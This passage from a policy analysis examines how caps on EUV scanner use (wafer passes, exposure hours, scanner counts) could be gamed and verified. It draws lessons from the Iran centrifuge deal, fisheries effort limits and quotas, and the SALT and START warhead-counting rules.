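Test wafers are harder to track because fabs reuse them. Semiconductor Digest discusses what to do when a factory's system does not adequately track these "non-product" wafers. Outside companies that restore them for reuse are supposed to re-mark each one with its original ID. If they can't read it, they mark the wafer as the chipmaker requests. A test wafer's ID can therefore change, so inspectors should count exposures at the scanner rather than rely on the ID to show how many times a wafer has been through one.

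A fab could also understate its total by counting each double-patterned layer as one pass. If three of a process's 20 EUV layers need two exposures each, a wafer takes 23 passes, and counting layers would leave out 13% of those passes. At 50,000 wafer starts a month, that is 150,000 passes a month. The error could be honest, because some fabs already group several steps into one move.

The agreement should count each full exposure of the wafer separately, even if two belong to the same layer. It should count a stitched High-NA layer as one pass, even though the scanner changes masks partway through. Mask changes alone wouldn't distinguish stitching from double patterning, but a counter that also recorded the total exposed area could tell them apart, because double patterning exposes the whole wafer twice.

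A chipmaker could instead delete passes from its logs. To make the deletion convincing, it would have to change the records of the scanner, the production system and the machines that coated, etched and measured the wafer. The amount of data makes it hard to delete every trace of a pass, but it also prevents inspectors from reading everything.

Inspectors could check a random sample of exposures. Sealed cameras or sensors would record the times of these exposures without revealing to the fab which ones had been chosen, and inspectors would later ask for the matching log entries. If the example fab had left out all 478,000 extra passes, 32% of its real total, a sample of ten would have a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% of passes were missing, inspectors would need a sample of about 230 for a 90% chance.

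Fabs could also send inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but any later change to the log would produce a different one. A chipmaker therefore couldn't rewrite old records without detection after learning of an upcoming inspection. It could still enter false data when first recording the log, so inspectors would still need the samples.

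### Mislabelled time under an hours cap

The easiest way to cheat an hours cap is to record production under another E10 state. If each scanner in a fleet of 100 processed wafers for two hours a day while the log showed maintenance, the fleet would gain 73,000 undeclared production hours a year. For scanners that are logged as processing wafers 70% of the time, that is 12% more than their declared hours. At 75 wafers per hour, the extra time yields about 5.5 million wafer passes a year.

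Some of the categories are ambiguous. E10 counts experiments as engineering time if production could have used the machine, but Robinson notes that the time should count as downtime if it couldn't. Nonscheduled time is also becoming less clear, because more fabs use it for short periods, including a "soft idle" state in which a machine needs only qualification tests before it returns to work. A fab might bring such a machine back for a few days while another undergoes long maintenance.

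These states help managers judge maintenance teams fairly, but they are a poor basis for a cap. The agreement should count all the time a scanner spends processing wafers, whatever state the fab declares. Automatic busy and idle signals would help measure this time, as would a sealed sensor that detects EUV light. Inspectors could check long periods of maintenance against replacement parts, repair notes and engineers' visits. They should look more closely at any scanner that spent weeks in maintenance without any of these.

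The rules also need to define when the clock starts and stops. In an earlier example, a scanner took 48 seconds per wafer, of which 32 were exposure. 600 hours of this work would count as 600 if the clock ran from loading to unloading, but as 400 if it ran only when the light was on. A chipmaker that used the longer definition for its baseline and the shorter one afterwards could print 50% more wafers while declaring the same number of hours.

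Under a cap on exposure hours, a fab can usually process more wafers per hour without breaking the rules. It can use stronger light or a lower dose, and it can group lots to avoid delays between them. If an inspector found 20% more wafers per hour, that would be evidence of higher productivity rather than a false report. Multiplying hours by rated throughput would limit only the increase that came from upgrades.

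### Inflated baselines

Chipmakers could start gaming a cap before it existed. If negotiators based each company's limit on its recent output, every company would have a reason to raise output during the talks. The fab with 30 scanners normally makes 1.0 million passes a month, but it could run at full capacity during the baseline year and receive a limit of 1.48 million.

The fab wouldn't need customers for the extra wafers, because a scanner can expose a reused test wafer as easily as a new one. It would pay mainly for resist, electricity and wear. These costs could be small compared with the value of the passes it would gain, since each pass for a gigawatt of Rubin supports about $25,000 of data-centre spending.

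An hours baseline would be even easier to inflate. A fab could slow its scanners from 75 wafers per hour to 60 and truthfully record 25% more hours for the same production. After the cap began, it could return to normal speed and print 25% more wafers within its limit.

If the cap counts scanners, a company could raise its baseline by keeping old machines it would otherwise have retired. Suppose it keeps ten NXE:3400Bs, each rated at 112 wafers per hour, until the agreement begins. If the rules allow replacements, it could then exchange them for ten NXE:3800Es, each with more than twice the rating. Under a rated-capacity cap, the old machines would still add 1,120 wafers per hour to the baseline, but that is less than the combined rating of five NXE:3800Es.

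Choosing a baseline period that ended before the talks became public would prevent most of this. Using the median of several years would also help. If the example fab made 1.0 million passes a month for two years and 1.48 million in the third, the average would be 1.16 million, but the median would stay at 1.0 million. However, a median also discounts honest growth. A fab that had grown from 0.5 million to 1.0 million and then 1.5 million would have to cut its production by a third.

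Inspectors could instead check the baseline against products delivered to customers, because passes on wafers that became finished chips are much harder to invent than passes on test wafers. The cap could be those passes plus a standard allowance for tests and rework, perhaps 10%. Every pass would still count against the cap, so a fab would gain nothing by inflating its test runs before the agreement and relabelling them afterwards.

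Chipmakers could also stockpile wafers that had already completed their EUV layers. If the example fab used all its spare capacity for the six months before a pass cap began, it would have about 143,000 extra wafers, nearly three months of normal production. It could finish and sell them later without using any of its allowance. Inspectors should therefore record the wafers in each fab on the day the cap begins and how many EUV passes each wafer has left. The parties could then deduct unusually large stocks from the first year's limit.

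A chipmaker can benefit just as much from the opposite error. If it leaves a scanner out of its first declaration, it never has to remove that scanner from the records later. Inspectors should therefore compare the first equipment register with ASML's delivery list before they accept any baseline. They have no equally complete outside list for checking logs of wafer passes and exposure hours, and a chipmaker that expects an agreement may have time to prepare false logs. Collecting fingerprints of the logs during negotiations would leave it less time.

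## How limits on centrifuges, fishing and missiles worked

Governments have already limited uranium centrifuges, fishing fleets and nuclear missiles. Each time they had to choose between counting machines, rating what the machines could do and measuring what the machines produced. The owners adapted, much as chipmakers would, and regulators often had to change the unit or add another. (Calculations in this section are this reference's own unless the text credits them to a source.)

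### Separative work as a capacity rating

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and weapons need. Most power reactors use uranium with up to 5% uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium usually contains at least 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the share slightly by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) at high speed, so enrichment plants connect many centrifuges in cascades.

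The industry rates a centrifuge in separative work units (SWU) per year. Separative work depends on how much uranium a plant processes and how far it changes the concentration:

separative work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

F, P and T are the kilograms of uranium in the feed, the enriched product and the depleted leftovers (the tails), and f, p and t are their shares of uranium-235. A large power reactor needs 25 tons of 3.75% fuel a year. Making that fuel from 210 tons of natural uranium takes 120,000 SWU, according to the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*. The formula gives the same result.

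Enriching natural uranium into enough material for one weapon takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU). A plant that starts with uranium already enriched to 3.4% needs only about 1,500, according to Glaser, Mian and colleagues in *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program*. About 70% of the enrichment work for a bomb is therefore already done in low-enriched uranium, which is why negotiators cared about stockpiles as well as centrifuges.

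A SWU rating can be as disputable as a throughput rating. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, the United States assumed that Iran's oldest model, the IR-1, produced 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, while Iran used a figure of 0.66. The Washington Institute derived 1.3 from remarks by the head of Iran's nuclear agency. For the 5,060 machines that Iran later kept, the lowest and highest figures give 3,340 and 6,580 SWU a year. The institute calculated that at the higher figure Iran could make the material for a weapon in seven or eight months, instead of the year that the United States wanted. It recommended a cap of 5,000 SWU a year rather than relying on the number of machines.

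### Numbers, models and stockpile in the Iran deal

In 2014 Iran had about 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges running and another 8,000 installed but idle. The United States wanted it to run fewer than 2,000, and Iran refused. That July, Iran's nuclear chief proposed negotiating over enrichment capacity, measured in separative work units (SWU), instead of the number of centrifuges, according to Ploughshares' *Iran Negotiations* (2014). Changing the unit did not by itself bring the sides closer. Iran's supreme leader said the other side wanted a limit of 10,000 SWU, while his officials said the country needed 190,000.

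Glaser and colleagues suggested a compromise that amounted to a rated-capacity cap. Iran would hold its total SWU roughly constant while replacing its IR-1s with about a fifth as many IR-2ms, a newer model. AP's *US, Iran discussing nuclear talks compromise* (2015) describes another idea, leaving most of the machines in place but re-piping the cascades to produce less. Experts warned that Iran could undo this faster than it could rebuild machines, although the re-piping might still take months. A chipmaker could reverse a software limit on a scanner's speed much sooner.

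The deal that Iran reached with six world powers and the EU in July 2015 limited several quantities at once, under terms set out in the European External Action Service's *Annex I*. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all IR-1s in their existing configuration. For 15 years, it could enrich to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kilograms of UF6 enriched to that level.

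Because all the machines were the same model, limiting their number also limited their capacity. The ratings in Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) show how much capacity a simple count would have missed if the models had differed.

| Model | SWU per machine per year | Installed in May 2025 | Capacity of 5,060 machines, SWU per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | About 0.8 | 7,260 | 4,000 |
| IR-2m | 4–5 | 7,060 | 20,000–25,000 |
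| IR-4 | 4–5 | 4,321 | 20,000–25,000 |
| IR-6 | 6–10 | 3,256 | 30,000–51,000 |
| IR-9 | 34–50 | 1 | 172,000–253,000 |

The upper figures for the IR-6 and IR-9 are Iranian claims. Even at the lower figures, Iran could have stayed at 5,060 machines and raised its capacity fivefold by switching to IR-2ms, or more than sevenfold by switching to IR-6s.

An EUV agreement could copy this rule by permitting only one scanner model in one configuration. It would then have to ban field upgrades and provide for replacing broken scanners once ASML no longer made that model. The Iran deal handled replacements by storing surplus IR-1s under seal. Before Iran replaced a machine, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed that it had failed. If the store fell to 500, Iran could make new IR-1s, but only as fast as the old ones broke down.

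The deal also allowed research but kept it from adding to production. Iran could test small numbers of newer centrifuges with uranium, but it had to remix the enriched and depleted streams afterwards. Destroying the wafers from research scanners would have a similar effect, though in both cases the owner still learns how to use the better machine.

### What inspectors measured

The IAEA checked each limit in a different way. Inspectors could enter the Natanz enrichment plant daily to see which machines Iran had installed. Electronic seals transmitted their status, and instruments measured enrichment while the plant was running. Baker borrows from these methods in proposals for AI treaties.

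Iran made its own centrifuges, so counting those at Natanz was not enough. Iran had to declare every rotor tube and bellows (the flexible joint between rotors), and inspectors could number and count them. It also had to declare the machines that formed these parts. In the chip industry, the equivalent would be tracking projection optics from ZEISS as well as finished scanners.

The deal allowed up to 24 days to resolve access to suspicious sites that Iran hadn't declared: 14 for the two sides to agree, seven for a joint commission to advise on a solution, and three for Iran to carry it out. In 24 days, a fab could alter a production log far more easily than it could remove a scanner and everything built around it.

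The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the cost of this monitoring and the related inspections at €10.4 million a year, a small fraction of the price of one EUV scanner.

### After the limits broke down

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018. Iran began dropping its commitments a year later, and by January 2020 it had stopped observing all the key operational limits, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its commitments altogether, including the extra inspections.

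The research permitted under the nuclear deal helped Iran expand quickly. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) describes how Iran moved centrifuge models it had tested under the deal into production. By August 2021, Iran had 1,044 IR-2m centrifuges installed in six cascades at Natanz, about as many as before the deal. Some of these probably came out of storage. Sealing surplus EUV scanners instead of destroying them would leave a similar reserve.

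By early 2025 Iran had almost 16,900 centrifuges enriching uranium, with a capacity of about 43,800 SWU a year, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025). From a baseline of 5,060 IR-1s at 0.8 SWU a year each, the number of machines had grown by a factor of 3.3 and their total capacity by a factor of almost 11.

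Capacity was also an incomplete guide to output. In December 2024 Iran changed the feed for two IR-6 cascades at its Fordow plant from uranium enriched to 5% to uranium enriched to 20%. The IAEA found that this significantly raised their output of 60% enriched uranium, to more than 34 kilograms a month. The increase required no change in the number of machines or their SWU rating. A more sensitive resist similarly lets the same scanner expose more wafers per hour.

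The size of the stockpile reflected accumulated enrichment. By May 2025 Iran held about 9,248 kilograms of enriched uranium. The limit was 300 kilograms of UF6, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, so the stock was roughly 46 times the limit. Part of it was also enriched to a much higher level than was permitted.

Inspectors lost track of Iran's centrifuges sooner than its nuclear material. In 2021 Iran ended the monitoring of centrifuge production, and in 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the nuclear deal. The IAEA says it can never restore its continuous record of how many centrifuges and rotors Iran has made. Iran Watch estimates that if Iran had made 10% more centrifuges than it installed at declared sites over the next four years, it would have had more than 1,300 unused advanced machines.

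Israeli and US strikes in June 2025 then destroyed or disabled almost 22,000 centrifuges, all that Iran had installed at its three enrichment sites, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025). A year later, the institute (2026) described a near-total loss of monitoring and a uranium stockpile that inspectors could not account for. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that more nuclear sites were attacked in the war that began in February 2026. In November the IAEA still didn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the 2025 strikes, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

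A register of EUV scanners would survive a break in inspectors' access better than records of wafer passes or exposure hours, because ASML holds delivery records outside the countries that use most of its scanners. If a government expelled inspectors for a year and the pass and hour counters stopped, nobody could later recover the missing totals with confidence.

### Boats, engine power and days at sea

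Fisheries managers can limit effort, for example through the number of boats, their engine power or their days at sea. They can instead limit the catch with quotas in tonnes. A standard equation connects the two:

catch = catchability × effort × size of the fish stock

Catchability is the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches. It rises as crews get better sonar, navigation, nets and winches, a process researchers call technological creep. *Technological development in fisheries management* (Eigaard et al.) estimates an average increase of 3.2% a year. Palomares and Pauly analysed more than 50 studies and estimated about 2% a year, according to ENN's *New technology allows fleets to double fishing capacity and deplete fish stocks*.

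Both rates are averages over very different fleets, so a regulator could not simply apply either as a constant. They still show how quickly a fixed limit can loosen. If effort stayed the same, fishing power would grow by 22% in ten years at the lower rate and 37% at the higher. It would double in 35 years at the lower rate and 22 years at the higher.

New EUV scanners have improved much faster. In ASML's tests, the speed of new low-NA models rose by about 11% a year from 2018 to 2025. A fleet's average speed rises more slowly because old scanners stay in use, although field upgrades narrow the gap.

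The University of British Columbia distinguishes a fleet's nominal effort, such as the number of boats using longlines, from its effective effort, which includes the gains from technology. Regulators can try to bring the nominal measure closer to the effective one, as the European Union did in its rules for depleted cod stocks. It restricted days at sea from 2003, and from 2009 it used kilowatt-days, which multiply a boat's engine power by the days it fishes. A boat with twice the engine power used its allowance twice as fast. Multiplying a scanner's exposure hours by its rated throughput would work the same way.

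Fishing limits measured in kilowatt-days did not account for better nets or sonar. *Impact of technological creep on fishing effort and fishing mortality* draws on interviews with people in French, Danish and Basque fleets. It lists features that regulators had not usually measured but that might strongly affect catches, including the type of gear, the length of net used each day and the size of the crew. Many trawlers had begun towing two nets side by side. A scanner's rated throughput would similarly leave out improvements in resists and pellicles.

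Regulators could check days at sea fairly easily because larger boats carried satellite transponders. Engine power was harder to check. An owner can have an engine certified at a reduced setting and later restore its full power, just as a chipmaker could register a scanner before unlocking its full speed. The EU abolished the cod effort limits in 2016 but kept its catch quotas and its ceilings on fleet size and engine power.

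A fishing fleet's total landings may hide technological creep, because better equipment can keep catches steady while the stock shrinks. Scanners don't deplete a stock, so faster ones should raise the number of wafer passes unless they also spend more time idle.

### Quotas, discards and false weights

A catch quota avoids the problem of rating boats, since a tonne of fish counts the same whichever boat lands it. But many quotas limited only landings, so crews could throw dead fish back without using any quota. They discarded small fish to save quota for more valuable ones, a practice known as high-grading. Boats that caught several species together also threw back those for which they had run out of quota.

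The official figures could then show full compliance while boats killed more fish than the quota was meant to allow. Between 2015 and 2019 the EU phased in an obligation to land catches of regulated species and count them against quotas, with some exemptions. The new rule counted more of the fish that boats killed, but it was harder to enforce because inspectors at the dock cannot see what a crew discards at sea. Some fisheries have used cameras on board.

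A cap on wafer passes would have the same gap if it left out rework and test wafers. The comparison goes no further, because a fab gains nothing by throwing away good wafers.

False reporting has also undermined quotas. In 2012 Scottish courts fined skippers who had landed tens of millions of pounds' worth of undeclared mackerel and herring, with help from fish processors that hid the true weights. Comparing a skipper's declaration with the buyer's records would not have exposed the fraud, because both sides profited from it. Inspectors who compare a fab's wafer passes with its customers' orders could be misled in the same way if the fab and its customers colluded.

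How a quota is divided matters as well as how it is measured. Alaska's halibut boats once fished against a shared limit, so each crew raced to catch fish before the others did. Owners invested in speed and capacity, and by the early 1990s the season in the main areas had shrunk to a few openings of about a day each. In 1995 regulators gave owners individual shares, and the season lengthened to about eight months. A national cap on wafer passes could start a similar race if companies had no individual allowances, with each fab printing as much as possible early in the year and keeping extra scanners to do it.

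### From missile launchers to warheads

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union in May 1972 that counted missile launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction, so neither side had to admit inspectors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet*, 2022).

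The agreement essentially froze launchers for five years at the number each side had operating or under construction. A side could add submarine launchers, up to an agreed level, only if it dismantled older ones, according to a summary from the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The treaty text in *1972 SALT I* (1972) also prohibited converting light-missile silos to hold heavy missiles. That rule limited one way to get more from each launcher but left a bigger one open.

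The United States had not added launchers since 1967, when it had 1,054 missiles on land and 656 on submarines, according to Russian Life (2007). But it was fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. The new Minuteman III carried three warheads, so replacing 100 single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs added 200 warheads and no launchers.

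US officials understood this when they signed. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972*, a set of US briefing notes, argued that the agreement interrupted Soviet programmes but "does not affect the things we are doing (MIRV)". The Soviet Union later deployed MIRVs too. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* concludes that the growth in warheads seriously undercut the SALT limits on both sides.

A scanner count could appeal to some governments for the same reason. A country whose chipmakers got the most from each machine, or expected the best upgrades, would give up less than its rivals.

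Later treaties brought warheads into the count by stages.

| Agreement | Main limits | How warheads counted |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Existing and unfinished launchers | They didn't |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 launchers and bombers, with at most 1,320 MIRVed missiles | Only through the limit on MIRVed missiles |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | A fixed number for each type of missile or bomber |
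| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads | The actual number on each missile, but one per bomber |

SALT II counted every missile of a type as carrying multiple independently targetable warheads once its owner had tested that type with them, so nobody had to look inside each missile. Registering a scanner at the highest speed its hardware can reach would follow the same logic. The United States never ratified SALT II, though both sides said they would observe it and the United States did so until 1986, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

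START I attributed a number of warheads to each missile type, so its warhead limit resembled a cap on rated capacity. New START counted the re-entry vehicles actually on each missile, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. Inspectors chose a missile at a base, and the host showed them its re-entry vehicles under covers, so they could check the number without learning how the warheads were designed. A sealed wafer counter would similarly be meant to show the quantity without revealing the design.

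New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many nuclear weapons. The treaty's real totals could therefore exceed 1,550 by a few hundred, according to the encyclopedia article *New START*. New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* argued that, under this rule, the treaty might not require any cut in deployed warheads. An agreement that gave High-NA passes too low a weight would similarly let a chipmaker exceed the intended limit, but only for layers that suit those scanners.

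Counting actual warheads also left countries able to add more later. The United States reduced its Minuteman IIIs to one warhead each, but many could still carry three. It could have put warheads back after leaving New START, just as a chipmaker under a cap on wafer passes could restart idle scanners. The treaty limited this reserve by also capping missiles and bombers. The Congressional Research Service puts the limit at 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A separate limit of 800 covered launchers and bombers, whether or not they were deployed.

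New START allowed 18 inspections a year. They stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The United States and Russia could still watch each other's silos and submarines by satellite, but they could no longer directly check the number of warheads inside.

### Where scanners differ

There are far fewer scanners than centrifuges, and one company, ASML, supplies them all. Iran had almost 22,000 centrifuges installed in 2025 and could make more, while ASML had sold only about 320 low-NA scanners worldwide by the end of that year. Scanners are also harder to hide, because the fab around them would have to be hidden too, while Iran Watch notes that a secret plant for 1,500 centrifuges would need about as much floor space as an ice hockey rink.

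EUV scanners need regular parts and service from ASML, which gives the Dutch government and its allies a way to enforce a cap after the scanners are delivered. Foreign governments could not stop Iran's centrifuges by withholding spare parts once Iran had learned to make the machines itself.

Rated throughput is also a much looser guide to production than separative work, even if inspectors measure both perfectly. Voûte and Lincy explain that a centrifuge must keep spinning once it reaches its optimal speed, so a rating in SWU can give a fairly good estimate of what a working plant produces. The average EUV scanner in 2022 completed about a quarter of the passes that an NXE:3600D's rating would allow.

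Finally, a wafer pass leaves no stockpile to weigh. Uranium that enters a plant must either stay inside or leave as product or tails, so inspectors can compare the amounts. Even with most other monitoring gone, the IAEA verified all 432.3 kilograms of UF6 enriched to 60% that Fordow had produced from November 2022 to May 2025, because it could measure each cylinder when Iran detached it. Warheads also stay in place long enough for an inspector to count them. A wafer pass, by contrast, lasts less than a minute at typical speeds, and later steps etch the pattern and bury it under other layers.
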